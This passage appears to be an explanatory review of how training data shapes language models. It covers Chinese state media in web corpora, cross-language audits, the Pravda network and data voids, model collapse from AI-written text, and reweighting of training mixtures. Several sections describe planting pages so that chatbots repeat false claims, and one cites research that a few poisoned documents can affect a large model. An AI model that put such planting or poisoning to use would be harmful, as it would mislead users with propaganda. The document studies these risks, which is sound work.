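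In the first study, they searched for its wording in the 189 million Chinese documents of CulturaX, a public corpus made from Common Crawl. They compared documents by their five-word sequences. If no sequence occurs twice in the same document, the measure is

similarity = shared / √(a × b)

where a and b are the numbers of sequences in the two documents and "shared" is the number that occur in both. A similarity of at least 0.2 counted as a match. For example, an article with 100 sequences matches a web page with 400 if they share 40, since 40/√(100 × 400) is 0.2. The low threshold allows for the menus and advertisements that surround an article on a web page.

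More than 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the Chinese text. The rate was about the same for pages that mention football or the weather, but it ranged from 3.3% to 24.0% for pages with keywords about political leaders and institutions. The pages from which a model would learn about Chinese politics are therefore much more likely than the average Chinese page to contain the government's wording.

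Matches for state wording outnumber pages from Chinese-language Wikipedia by 41 to 1. This widely repeated comparison is uneven because it counts state wording on any website but Wikipedia's text only on Wikipedia itself. When the researchers searched the whole corpus for wording from a similar amount of Wikipedia text, the ratio fell to 12 to 1.

Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news site, so a blocklist of such sites would leave most of the copied text in the corpus. Removing duplicates doesn't solve the problem either, since CulturaX's developers had already removed them. The true extent of state influence is probably greater than 1.64%, because the two collections contain only some of the text that the government scripts or promotes, and a search for copied wording cannot detect censorship.

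### Evidence that commercial models have read it

Because commercial training data is secret, the second study tested whether OpenAI's and Anthropic's models reproduce text from state-coordinated media. Waight and colleagues picked 1,000 phrases of 20 words each that best distinguish state-coordinated media from other Chinese web text. They gave five models the first ten words of each phrase and checked whether each model's continuation nearly matched the original.

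The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, and did at least as well on these as on phrases typical of the Chinese web. The state phrases were probably in the training data. Official language is often formulaic, which can make a phrase predictable even if a model was not trained on it, but the researchers estimated that the state phrases were harder to predict than the ordinary ones. The percentages do not show how much state media the training data contains, because models memorise only a small part of their training data and the researchers chose distinctive, repeated phrases.

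### What happens when a model reads more of it

The third study is the most direct test of cause and effect, because the researchers changed the training text themselves. They took Llama 2, a model with 13 billion parameters that had seen very little Chinese, and continued its pretraining on one of three sets of Chinese documents:

- news articles that the government had scripted
- other articles from state-controlled media, matched by topic, date and length
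- general web pages from CulturaX that did not match state-coordinated media

They then gave every version the same English-language post-training and asked each one 144 questions about China. They used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer was more favourable to the Chinese government than the answer from a version without the extra Chinese text. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave the more favourable answer to questions in Chinese nearly 80% of the time, where 50% would mean no difference.

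That figure measures how often the answers were more favourable, but not how much more favourable they were. One example shows that the difference could be large. Asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered that it is. After training on 64,000 scripted articles, the model denied it and called China a democracy.

All three sets, including the general web pages, made the answers more favourable, so some of the effect comes from Chinese text of any kind. The scripted articles had the largest effect, which subject matter alone can't explain, because the other state-media articles covered similar subjects in the same period. The effect also spread to other languages, most strongly to those that share characters with simplified Chinese, such as traditional Chinese and Japanese.

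The experiment shows that state-scripted text can change a model's answers, but the effect may be smaller in commercial products. Llama 2 was trained on the Chinese articles last, which probably increased their influence, and its training data contained little other Chinese text to balance them. Waight and colleagues repeated the experiment with the newer Llama 3.1, but nobody outside AI companies knows how closely either experiment resembles the training of commercial models.

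### The same question in Chinese and English

Commercial models learn from both Chinese and English text, but their answers to questions in Chinese draw more heavily on Chinese text. If state media has influenced a model, its answers about China's government should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. In the fourth study, nine research assistants compared pairs of answers from GPT-3.5 to 70 questions about Chinese leaders, institutions and politics. They read both answers in the same language and did not know which one was a translation. They judged the answer to the question asked in Chinese more favourable in 75.3% of comparisons. For 191 questions that were not about China, the figure was 52.8%, close to chance.

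Waight and colleagues then had language models judge answers to a larger set of questions. The answers to Chinese questions about China were more favourable 72.6% of the time for GPT-3.5 and 84.0% for GPT-4o, and 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The more capable model in each family had the higher percentage. Several models also answered more favourably about Russia and North Korea in Chinese, which fits the friendlier coverage those governments might get in Chinese state media.

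The fifth study repeated the comparison with questions that real people had put to ChatGPT or posted on Chinese question-and-answer sites, and got similar results. It also found that half of a sample of Chinese-language political requests to ChatGPT were for a piece of writing, such as a school essay or work document, and 30% were for information or opinions. A slant in the answers can therefore end up in text that people present as their own.

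In these comparisons, the researchers varied only the language of the question, so the language must have caused the difference in the answers. They could not show in the same way that state media was the reason. People who write in Chinese may simply think better of China's government, or companies may have trained their models differently in the two languages. Censorship also makes it hard to tell sincere approval from the absence of published criticism.

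### Press freedom in 37 countries

The sixth study tested whether the pattern extends beyond China. Waight and colleagues chose 37 countries that are each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of their official language, such as Vietnam, Turkmenistan, Poland and Iceland. One government's media policy can influence most of the text in such a language. Spanish would be a poor choice because no single government controls what people publish in it.

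They asked four models about 134 questions per country, in English and in the local language, and compared the results with Reporters Without Borders' press freedom ranking. The less free the press, the more often the local-language answer was more favourable than the English one. In the freest countries, the answers were similar in both languages or slightly more critical in the local language. This may be because outlets that compete for readers publish more negative news.

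This is a correlation, and countries with a free press also differ from others in wealth, political system and the amount of text they put online. The researchers ruled out one alternative explanation, that some languages make a model more polite about every government, because the pattern did not appear when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages. The pattern persisted when they used Spanish or Chinese instead of English for comparison.

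The case for state influence depends on combining the studies, as Waight and colleagues acknowledge. Only the Llama experiment shows directly that state media changes a model's answers, and it used a small model in artificial conditions. The corpus search and the phrase test make it very likely that commercial models were trained on state media. The comparisons of languages and countries show the pattern one would expect if that training had affected the models' answers. State media is a good explanation for all six results, but how much of the effect it accounts for in any commercial model is unknown.

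Institutions other than governments could also have this effect. Waight and colleagues expect it to be strongest when an institution publishes a lot of consistently worded text in a language that has little other text and few speakers elsewhere. They found signs of it in a smaller study of official vaccination schedules, where the influence could be useful. English corpora have political slants too, but their text comes from so many publishers in so many countries that no one government can easily dominate them.

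### The results on current models

The paper spent almost a year and a half in peer review, and companies had retired most of the models it covered by the time it appeared. The researchers therefore repeated several of the studies on newer models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. Messing (2026), a co-author, reports a correlation of −0.89 between press freedom and how favourable the local-language answers were, across the 37 countries and China. A value of −1 would mean the two followed a straight line exactly. The correlation measures how closely they move together, so the differences in tone could still be small.

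In *Model Audit*'s new comparison of languages, all nine models were more favourable to China's leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. Refusals complicate this result. Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V4 Pro each refused more than a fifth of the questions in at least one language. The researchers dropped those questions, whereas the original study had kept them. If models tend to refuse the most sensitive questions, the remaining ones are not a fair sample. In *Cross-National Audit*'s comparison of countries, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions and GPT-5.5 refused 2.5%.

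A model can be slanted even if its answers differ little between languages. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model, had a small gap between languages because its English answers already favoured the Chinese government. To find such cases, the researchers compared different models' answers in the same language. *Cross-Model Audit* describes how they combined these results with the comparisons between languages, using a statistical method called a Bradley–Terry model. This method gives each model a strength in each language, and the ratio of two strengths equals the odds that one model's answer is more favourable than the other's. DeepSeek V4 Pro's odds against an average competitor were about 40 to 1, so its answer would be more favourable in about 98% of such comparisons. Its developer is subject to Chinese regulation, so this result could come from deliberate choices in training rather than from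 the state of the Chinese web.

Messing also reports that newer models complete far more of the state phrases than the older ones did, but this comparison is less secure because the test changed. *Memorization Evidence* notes that the newer models were told to continue the text without comment and could write up to 256 tokens, while the older ones had a limit of 64. It is fairer to compare state phrases with ordinary web phrases within each model, and the newer models still completed the state phrases at least as often.

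These effects can occur without a plan to influence AI. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of U.S.-based LLMs* reports no evidence that governments have deliberately tried to influence AI, though the researchers expect future attempts.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

Other researchers believe that such attempts have already begun. The Pravda network is a large group of websites that publish pro-Kremlin claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports an estimate that the network published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024. In March 2025, NewsGuard, which rates news sources, concluded that the network mainly targeted chatbots rather than human readers. It tested ten leading chatbots and, according to The Japan Times, found that they repeated the network's falsehoods more than 33% of the time.

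The supposed technique became known as "LLM grooming". Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues disputed NewsGuard's evidence in *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (2025). They objected that the company had not published all its questions or its rules for classifying answers, that many questions were obscure, and that it had counted some answers that repeated a claim only to identify it as disinformation.

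In April 2025, Alyukov and colleagues put 13 questions to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok. They asked each chatbot every question four times in Manchester and four times in Bern, which produced 416 answers. Only 21 answers (5%) supported a false claim, and Gemini gave two-thirds of those. Thirty-four answers (8%), almost all from Copilot, cited a Pravda site, and four of these used the site to support a false claim. Most of the others expressed some doubt about the claim, but about a third presented it as one side of "conflicting reports". Only one warned that the Pravda site was a source of disinformation.

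The researchers attribute these citations to data voids, topics with so few reliable documents that a search easily finds unreliable ones first. Reputable newspapers have covered the main disputes about the war in Ukraine at length, but few have written about a particular laboratory in a particular town. If a Pravda site has the only page on that laboratory, a search engine will return it.

The pattern of citations supports this explanation. Three of the 13 questions concerned famous claims that news organisations had widely debunked, and none of the 96 answers to them cited a Pravda site. The five questions taken from NewsGuard's report produced 14 citations in 160 answers (9%). The five questions modelled on very specific Pravda stories produced 20 in 160 answers (13%).

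However, with only 13 questions, a single question can change the result considerably. If all four systems had repeated one hoax as fact every time, that question alone would have added 7.7 percentage points to the total. Asking the same question 32 times shows how stable the answers are, but not how the systems would respond to other claims.

Data voids and deliberate planting can also occur together, and Alyukov and colleagues recognise that people can create data voids on purpose. If planted pages had changed the models through training, one might expect to see their influence on many kinds of question, and the researchers found little sign of that. But someone who wants a chatbot to find a page through search would do best to choose a topic that nobody else covers, such as an invented event, which no honest reporter will have written about. Their results are therefore stronger evidence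 against widespread influence than against planting on obscure topics.

### Why audits find such different rates

Later audits have produced even more varied results.

| Audit | Questions | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, March 2025 | Claims from the Pravda network | Repeating the claim | 33% |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 13 on Kremlin-linked claims, 10 of them very specific | Supporting the claim | 5% |
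| NPR, July 2026 | 30 on claims by Russia, China and Iran | Failing to debunk the claim clearly | About 25% |
| GDI, October 2026 | Claims that mainstream media had not covered | Repeating the claim, even with a warning | 70% and 71% |
| Greene and Shapiro, December 2026 | 6,000 based on propaganda and news | Agreeing with a Kremlin narrative | Under 10% |

The choice of questions can account for much of this variation. If w is the share of an audit's questions that concern data voids, the overall rate is

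rate = w × r_void + (1 − w) × r_other

where r_void and r_other are how often the chatbot repeats false claims on the two kinds of topic. Suppose a chatbot repeats 60% of claims in data voids and 4% of others. An audit made up entirely of data voids would report 60%, one with an even mixture 32%, and one with 5% data voids about 7%. All three would be correct descriptions of the same chatbot's answers to their questions.

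For *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), the Global Disinformation Index (GDI), a group that tracks disinformation, set out to find the worst cases. Its researchers looked for topics that Kremlin-aligned sites promoted and mainstream media ignored, then asked Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large about them. One question was whether Russia had taken control of Volnoye, a village in Ukraine. According to GDI, no mainstream outlet had reported that Russia had captured the village because it had not happened. In eight answers to the question, Mistral sometimes presented the capture as a fact, sometimes attributed the claim to Russia's defence ministry, with or without a warning, and sometimes found no evidence for it.

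Claude repeated a contested or false claim in 70% of its 128 answers and Mistral in 71%. These rates are a poor guide to ordinary use, since GDI chose the topics because they lacked reliable coverage. But they do suggest that data voids are still a problem for newer models.

Audit results also depend on what counts as a failure. Claude and Mistral repeated claims at almost the same rate, but an audit that counted only claims presented as true would find a large difference between them. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Claude presented it as true in 28% and Mistral in 48%, or about 20% of all Claude's answers and 34% of all Mistral's. Claude warned about or contradicted the claim in 60% of the answers that repeated it, compared with 20% for Mistral.

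NPR tested chatbots on 15 claims that NewsGuard had already investigated, which made the claims less likely to fall into data voids. For each claim, the testers asked one neutral question and one that assumed the claim was true. For example, they asked six chatbots why Ukraine had bombed a historic Ukrainian monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. All six corrected the premise. On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time.

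The remaining quarter includes partly correct answers. When asked whether thousands of Ukrainian soldiers had stayed in France illegally after medical treatment, Meta AI wrongly attributed the story to the French magazine *Le Point*. Six paragraphs into the answer, it added that it could not find official confirmation. NPR did not count this as a debunking because a reader might well stop reading before the warning.

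The wording of a question can also affect which sources a chatbot cites. In one audit, ISD, a research group that studies extremism and disinformation, found Kremlin-attributed sources in almost a quarter of answers to questions written to elicit pro-Russian views, but in just over 10% of answers to neutral ones. FDD (2026), a US think tank's report on foreign influence, measured citations of state-aligned media because there is no universal standard for bias. Citation counts do not measure how often chatbots repeat false claims, because a chatbot may cite a state outlet to correct it, or repeat its claim without naming it.

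### The largest audit

In *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) summarise a much larger audit. Their program wrote 6,000 questions based on Kremlin propaganda and on news about Ukraine, put them to five leading models, and collected nearly 90,000 answers. Even when the questions came from propaganda, fewer than 10% of the answers agreed with a Kremlin narrative, and the rate was lower still for ordinary questions about Ukraine. When the models presented the Kremlin's view of events, they questioned it more than half the time.

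No model did best on every measure. Gemini did not cite Kremlin-linked sites, Claude almost always corrected the Kremlin views it presented, and ChatGPT rarely agreed with Kremlin positions. A ranking based on one measure could therefore mislead people about which chatbot is safest.

Small audits overstate the problem when researchers choose questions that they expect chatbots to get wrong. In *Systematic Evaluation of Nation-State Propaganda in LLM Outputs*, Greene and Shapiro (2026) criticise this, noting that earlier researchers had not explained clearly how they wrote their questions. But they argue that earlier audits exaggerated the problem mainly because they were too small. Small size alone would not explain this, since a small random sample is as likely to produce a rate that is too low as one that is too high. Greene and Shapiro's own method has the advantage of being repeatable.

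Their result is the best available estimate for general questions about the war, and it makes a rate of one in three look implausible for ordinary users. It is consistent with GDI's findings, because an average over thousands of questions can hide a high rate on a few obscure topics. Estimating the full risk would require knowing how often people ask about data voids. Google complained that NPR's questions were rare and unrepresentative, but AI companies have not published the data needed to check this. Alyukov and colleagues ask them to release aggregated figures.

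The evidence is also limited by language, because Alyukov and colleagues and NPR asked their questions only in English. When someone asks about a disputed subject in Chinese, the model may have learned from state-influenced text and its search may also return state-run pages. In a separate test, NewsGuard asked chatbots in Mandarin how many people in Taiwan had signed a petition to impeach the president. DeepSeek relied on the Russian state outlet Sputnik for the false claim that more than a third of the population had signed. Copilot cited AmigoNews.net, which belongs to a network of 13 fake news sites reportedly controlled by the Chinese government. When NPR asked ChatGPT about the petition in English, the answer included a warning that the numbers seemed to come from Chinese state media.

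### Planting pages for search and for training

A planted page can influence a chatbot through search as soon as the search engine has indexed it, and the influence can end when the page disappears from the results. Companies can also respond to individual failures. After NPR told Microsoft which questions Bing's search summaries had answered badly, Bing stopped showing summaries for those questions. Text in training data is harder to deal with because the developer cannot simply delete its effect from the finished model.

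In 2025, researchers at Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute found that a small number of planted documents can affect even a large model. This makes influence through training a realistic concern, but it does not show that the Pravda network has influenced models this way. The audits by Alyukov and colleagues, NPR and GDI all tested chatbots that could search the web, so a false answer could have come from a page the chatbot had just retrieved rather than from its training data.

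One of GDI's experiments shows how hard it is to separate the two. The researchers gave Claude a list of 191 sites to exclude from its searches. The sites turned up in the searches for 30 of 34 answers without the list, and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim hardly differed, at 10 and 13 of the 34. Other websites may have repeated the claims, or the model may have accepted them from the wording of the question or from its training. The experiment could also have missed a real benefit from the list because it had so few answers.

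Publishing reliable information could improve AI answers through both search and training. NPR describes a working paper in which the researcher Morgan Wack found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often on subjects with many questionable sources and few reliable ones. Wack and other researchers also found that fact-checking articles may greatly improve a model's answers once they enter its training data. However, anyone can publish an invented claim immediately, while fact-checkers have to investigate it before they can correct it.

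## When AI output becomes source material

AI-written pages can influence later AI systems even if nobody intends them to. For example, a hair salon might publish a page that a chatbot wrote. A crawler could then copy the page into the training data for a new model, or another chatbot could find it in a search and repeat its contents. Either way, any errors and omissions in the page become part of another model's source material.

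### How much of the web AI has written

A 2022 Europol report estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025). Measured shares are much lower, but they depend on which pages researchers count.

*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) analysed 5.1 million pages from Common Crawl snapshots between 2019 and 2026. The Pew Research Center's *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?* (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026) sampled English-language pages from the same archive. The company Graphite looked only at articles and lists with a publication date, according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026).

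| Study | Pages counted | Share with AI text |
|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | All languages, August 2026 | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, July 2026 | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English, dated after ChatGPT's release | 35% |
| Graphite | New English articles and lists, since early 2025 | About half |

All these figures rely on detectors, programs that look for wording typical of AI. Visokay and colleagues corrected for the detectors' mistakes, using texts of known origin and pages from before 2022, while Bestvater and colleagues reported the share of pages that one detector flagged. The corrections are imperfect, since the corrected estimates for 2019, when hardly any AI-written pages existed, still range from 0.8% to 4.9% across groups of sites. The 35% figure has a different weakness, because Pew Research Center could find a publication date for only 10% to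 15% of pages.

AI's share of new articles has levelled off, but its share of all pages is still rising, by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025. Even if the share of new pages containing AI text stays at half, the share of all pages will keep rising towards half as new pages come to outnumber old ones.

AI text is less common on prominent sites. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6% of pages from the sites best connected to others, such as Wikimedia and Harvard, and on 27.5% of pages from the least connected, mostly small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. A developer who favours well-connected sites will therefore collect less of it. Quality classifiers may not help, because some score pages higher after a language model has rewritten them in the style of Wikipedia. The 24% also includes pages that people wrote and AI only edited, which may contain facts that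 no model had learned.

### How rare items disappear

*AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) gave the first prominent demonstration of "model collapse", the degradation that occurs when each model learns from the output of the one before. The models first lose rare items, and later produce text that has little in common with the original data.

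Suppose a fact makes up 0.1% of a source. A random sample of 1,000 items misses it with a probability of 0.999^1000, or about 37%. If the next model learns only from a sample that misses the fact, it cannot pass the fact on, so the fact is permanently lost. Larger samples preserve more facts but can still miss rarer ones. A sample of 10,000 would almost certainly include this fact, but would have a 37% chance of missing one that makes up 0.01% of the source.

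The items that survive also gain or lose share by chance. Shumailov and colleagues show that if this continues long enough, only one item remains, and that each item's chance of being that one equals its original share. In the earlier lightning example, where 70% of passages repeat the myth, the myth would have a 70% chance of ending up as the only answer, and the truth a 30% chance.

Random sampling therefore leaves the majority's share unchanged on average, but sharpened sampling increases it. If each model learns the exact proportions in its training text but writes at a temperature of 0.5, the myth's share rises from 70% to 84% in one generation, 97% in two and 99.9% in three.

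Quantities such as height or income lose their extremes in a similar way. Suppose a model estimates the mean and variance (a measure of spread) of a normal distribution, or bell curve, from M samples, then generates M new samples for the next model. The maximum-likelihood estimate of the variance, the value that makes the samples most probable, is the average squared distance from the samples' own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so the estimate is on average a little too small:

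expected variance after n generations = (1 − 1/M)^n × original variance

With M = 100, each generation loses 1% of the variance on average, and about 37% remains after 100 generations.

Dividing by M − 1 instead of M removes this average loss. Even so, Shumailov and colleagues prove that the variance falls to zero with probability 1, as does *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) for a single quantity. For example, if each generation multiplies the variance by either 1.5 or 0.5 with equal probability, the average factor is 1, but one increase and one decrease leave only 0.75 of the original variance. The variance shrinks in nearly all runs, but in a few it becomes enormous, which keeps the average from falling.

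Shumailov and colleagues also tested OPT-125m, a language model with 125 million parameters. They trained it further on Wikipedia text, had it write continuations of the passages, and trained the next generation on those continuations. Given a passage about medieval church towers, an early model kept writing about architecture, while the ninth generation listed jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later models produced more of the text that the original model was likely to produce, but also some that it would never have produced.

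Two details make the result less alarming. When the researchers kept a random 10% of the original data in each generation, performance declined only slightly. They also generated text with beam search, which probably worsened the loss of variety because it looks for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random.

### Replacing old text or adding to it

In most early experiments, each generation's output replaced the previous data. But new web pages don't usually delete old ones. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared replacing the data with adding to it. For a simple model that fits a straight-line relationship, they give these expected errors after n generations:

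replacing: error = c × n

adding: error = c × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²)

Here c is the error of the first model, which depends on the noise in the data, the number of inputs and the number of samples. After ten generations, the error is 10c if new data replaces the old and 1.55c if it is added to the old. If data is added, the error never exceeds (π²/6)c, or about 1.64c, however many generations follow. The tenth generation supplies only a tenth of the accumulated data, so its noise has a tenth of the influence and, because the error is squared, adds only c/100 to the total.

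Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained small language models, with 9 million to 125 million parameters, on short children's stories, then trained each new generation on stories written by earlier models. The models got worse when each generation's stories replaced the last, but stayed as good or improved when the researchers kept all the stories. Models also got worse, though more slowly, when the researchers replaced the old stories with a growing number of new ones, so the quantity of text alone did not explain the difference. The original stories came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the experiment does not test whether human text has special value.

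A low average error can hide the loss of rare details. In a test with photographs of faces, adding data slowed this loss but did not stop it. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but no longer seemed to include glasses or accessories.

Rare facts can also become harder to find in a corpus that keeps every original document. Suppose 10 of 1,000 human-written documents mention a local custom, and models then add 9,000 documents that don't. All ten originals remain, but their share falls from 1% to 0.1%. A model that reproduces the corpus's proportions would mention the custom a tenth as often.

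### The debate in 2026

*Context Collapse* (2026) studies a case between these two extremes, in which the data are normally distributed and each dataset replaces the last but is larger. It proves that the variance survives only if the datasets grow faster than linearly. The formula above shows why this condition matters less than it might seem. With datasets of 100, 200, 300 and so on, the expected variance eventually falls to zero, but too slowly for any developer to notice. About 95% is left after 100 generations, and losing half would take roughly 10^30 generations.

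*Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) gives an exact condition for avoiding collapse in repeated estimates of normal distributions. *Markovian Generation Chains in Large Language Models* (2026) cites an analysis by Schaeffer and colleagues, who argue that collapse is severe only under strong assumptions and may be milder in realistic training. Part of the dispute is over the term "model collapse" itself, for which Gerstgrasser and colleagues count at least four meanings in the literature, from an error that grows without limit to a loss of all but a few kinds of output.

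The theorems also leave out people's choices. *Technohybridism* (2026), a paper on AI's influence on a community's language, points out that people or institutions choose which AI text survives. Their selection can remove errors, but it can also push every generation in the same direction. Suppose half of a model's answers are confident and half are cautious, and people are twice as likely to publish the confident ones. If each new model learns only from the published answers, the confident share rises to 67%, then 80%, then 89%. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes research with a similar result, in which repeated training on output selected by a reward model gradually optimises for whatever the reward model scores highly.

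Complete collapse is unlikely for developers who keep their older text and continue to collect human writing. Dilution of already rare facts and viewpoints is a more realistic worry, and a test of average performance may not detect it.

### Encyclopedias in the loop

An AI-written page can influence a chatbot's answers through retrieval, without any new training. *RAG Collapse* (2026) reports that a model's responses collapse when the retrieved documents are ones the model itself generated. Some retrievers also rank AI-written text above human text with the same meaning, which would bring more AI-written text into answers.

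Grokipedia, which the chatbot Grok writes, is the clearest example. The search-data company Ahrefs found that ChatGPT cited it in more than 263,000 responses to 13.6 million prompts, or about 1.9%, according to a Verge report quoted in beSpacific's *ChatGPT isn’t the only chatbot pulling answers from Elon Musk’s Grokipedia*. Google's AI products, Perplexity and Microsoft's assistant had also begun to cite it. In *Wikipedia vs Grokipedia*, Ahrefs later counted 356,200 citations of Grokipedia across several AI systems, compared with 24.9 million of Wikipedia.

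These counts don't show how many of the answers were wrong, and they may be out of date. Stan Ventures, a search-marketing company, reports that Google's AI Overviews cited Grokipedia less as the site's pages fell in Google's search results in February and March 2026. The company also reports that ChatGPT had already stopped citing the site.

Citing a page that nobody updates can spread outdated information. DiResta and Robertson found that Grokipedia's entry on SpaceX did not mention the company's June 2026 stock market listing weeks later, because the system that reviewed edits had stopped. Grok has since begun checking articles again, according to Монахова's Russian-language report, *Grok снова начал проверять статьи в ИИ-энциклопедии Илона Маска*.

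Grokipedia has also begun to cite itself. *Epistemic Substitution* (Mehdizadeh, Khazaee and Hilbert, 2025, updated since) examined Grokipedia's articles on 1,000 of Wikipedia's most frequently edited subjects in September 2026 and found 269 links to Grokipedia in the references of 29 articles, including those on Iran and Israel. These links are only about 0.1% of all the citations, but each one looks like support for a claim while adding no independent evidence. A smaller sample of 69 articles from November 2025 contained no such links.

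Wikipedia's smallest editions have a related problem with machine translation. The journalist Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that volunteers on four African-language editions estimated that 40% to 60% of their articles were uncorrected machine translations. These figures don't come from a systematic count. In a language with little other text online, such articles can make up much of the next translation model's training data. A quality filter that uses that Wikipedia as an example of good writing would then favour pages with the same mistakes.

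### Less variety without retraining

Even if training data never deteriorated, people could still encounter a narrower range of knowledge by asking chatbots instead of consulting many sources. Andrew Peterson calls this "knowledge collapse". In his mathematical model, members of a community can pay full price to learn from the whole range of knowledge, or less to learn from an AI system that leaves out the extremes. In his simulations, under default assumptions, public beliefs end up 2.3 times further from the truth with a 20% discount on the AI system than with no discount. Collapse is not inevitable, because people in the model can notice that rare knowledge is valuable and go back to paying for it.

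Researchers can measure how much a model's answers vary by sorting them into distinct claims. One measure, borrowed from ecology, is the effective number of claims:

effective number = exp(−Σ p ln p)

where p is each claim's share of the total. Four equally common claims give an effective number of 4. If one claim makes up 97% and the other three 1% each, the effective number is only 1.2, although a list would still show four claims.

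In *What and Whose Knowledge?* (2025), Wright and colleagues measured the variety of claims in 27 language models' answers about 155 topics connected with 12 countries. They used 200 prompts based on real users' chats. Newer models generally produced more varied claims than older ones, which is evidence against a steady decline in variety so far. However, nearly all the models produced less variety than a basic web search, and larger models produced less than smaller ones. The study measured variety across many answers on each topic, but a user who asks once sees only one answer.

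Letting the models retrieve documents increased the variety, but this benefit depends on the documents themselves being varied. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) argues for a different safeguard, a diverse set of models.

Changes in wording are already visible on the web. Bestvater and colleagues found that, among pages dated after ChatGPT's release, the construction "it's not just X, it's Y" has become nearly three times as common since 2023, and the dashes that chatbots favour have become about twice as common. These changes show that style is converging, but they don't show that knowledge is converging too. Wright and colleagues found a clearer imbalance in content. On country-specific topics, what the models had learned in training reflected English-language knowledge more than local-language knowledge.

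## Reweighting, filtering and documenting training data

Developers can give some documents in a corpus more weight, add new ones, remove a whole subject, and publish a record of what they did. They can't control what people wrote or which crawlers a website allowed.

### What weights can restore

The simplest correction gives every document a weight that compares its share of the target with its share of the corpus:

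w(x) = p_target(x) / p_train(x)

In the earlier example, the original collection was 80% group A and 20% group B, and filters left 720 documents from A and 100 from B. Dividing the target shares by the current ones gives the same weights as before, 0.91 for A and 1.64 for B, and doesn't require knowing the survival rates.

Weighting has a cost, because the corpus then depends more heavily on fewer documents. Statisticians express it as an effective sample size:

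effective size = (sum of w)² / (sum of w²)

The effective size is roughly the number of equally weighted documents that would give an average of the same precision. Here the weights add up to 820 and their squares to about 867, so the effective size is 820²/867, or about 776. Restoring the balance therefore reduces the corpus's effective size by about 5%.

If only 10 of B's documents had survived, each would need a weight of 14.6, and the 730 documents would have an effective sample size of about 205. If one of those ten contained a mistake, that document would make up 2% of the weighted corpus. Reweighting could not restore B's share if none of its documents had survived.

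Weights also correct only the differences that the developer measured. In the earlier example of the failed treatment, the filter may have cut the share of B's documents that report failure from 60% to 30%. Giving all of B's remaining documents a weight of 1.64 would leave that share at 30%.

Some newer methods weight individual documents to improve a model's scores rather than to restore lost proportions. Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Spokes*, calculated how each document would change a small model's parameters, then favoured documents whose effects differed from those of the others. Billion-parameter models trained on this selection scored 0.4 to 0.5 points higher on average than models trained on a random one. Also using quality scores raised the gain to about 1.5 points. Judging from their figures, selecting for quality alone did about half a point worse than selecting at random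 on the less heavily filtered of their two corpora.

A diverse selection may not be representative, because a document gains weight by being unlike the others, regardless of how many people share its view. The quality scores came from the FineWeb-Edu classifier, so the selection can also inherit that classifier's bias toward certain styles and subjects.

### Balancing languages

For languages, developers seldom set a target share for each one. They usually sample every language in proportion to its size raised to a power:

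share of language i = n_i^a / (sum of n_j^a over all languages)

Here n is the amount of text in a language, and a lies between 0 and 1. Setting a to 1 keeps the original proportions, and setting it to 0 gives every language the same share. Many papers write the exponent as 1/τ and call τ the temperature. The same formula is used to sharpen a model's answers, but temperatures above 1 make the shares more equal.

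Suppose a corpus has 99 times as much text in one language as in another, and the exponent a is 0.3. Since 99^0.3 is about 3.97, the smaller language's share rises from 1% to 1/4.97, or about 20%. If the training run is as long as the corpus, the model trains on each text in the smaller language about 20 times, but on only about four fifths of the text in the larger one.

Repeated text gradually loses its value. Dag, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Multilingual Mixture-of-Experts*, estimate how much new text it is worth with the formula

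effective text = U + (U/r)(1 − e^(−rR))

where U is the amount of unique text, R is the number of extra passes through it, and r controls how fast its value fades. If r were 0.1, reading a text 20 times would be worth about 9.5 times as much as reading it once, and no number of repetitions would be worth more than 11 times as much.

Dag and colleagues used an exponent of 0.3 in their experiments, but some developers make much smaller corrections. *Equity with Efficiency* (2026) describes a mixture for Southeast Asia in which a temperature of 1.21 reduced English from 94.3% of the text to 89.7%. This nearly doubled the combined share of the other languages.

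Strong corrections can have side effects. In *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining* (2025), Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues trained models with 3 billion parameters on English and 25 to 400 other languages, keeping English at 40% of the text. The models scored 49% to 50% on English benchmarks when the other languages kept their natural proportions, but 42% to 44% at a sampling temperature of 3.3, which gives smaller languages a larger share.

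Since the amount of English was the same, the difference must come from the rest of the mixture. Foroutan and colleagues suggest that English benefits from related languages with plenty of text, such as German and French, and that text in the smallest languages is often noisy. This may not be the whole explanation, because with 25 languages the two models predicted English text almost equally well even though their benchmark scores differed by seven points.

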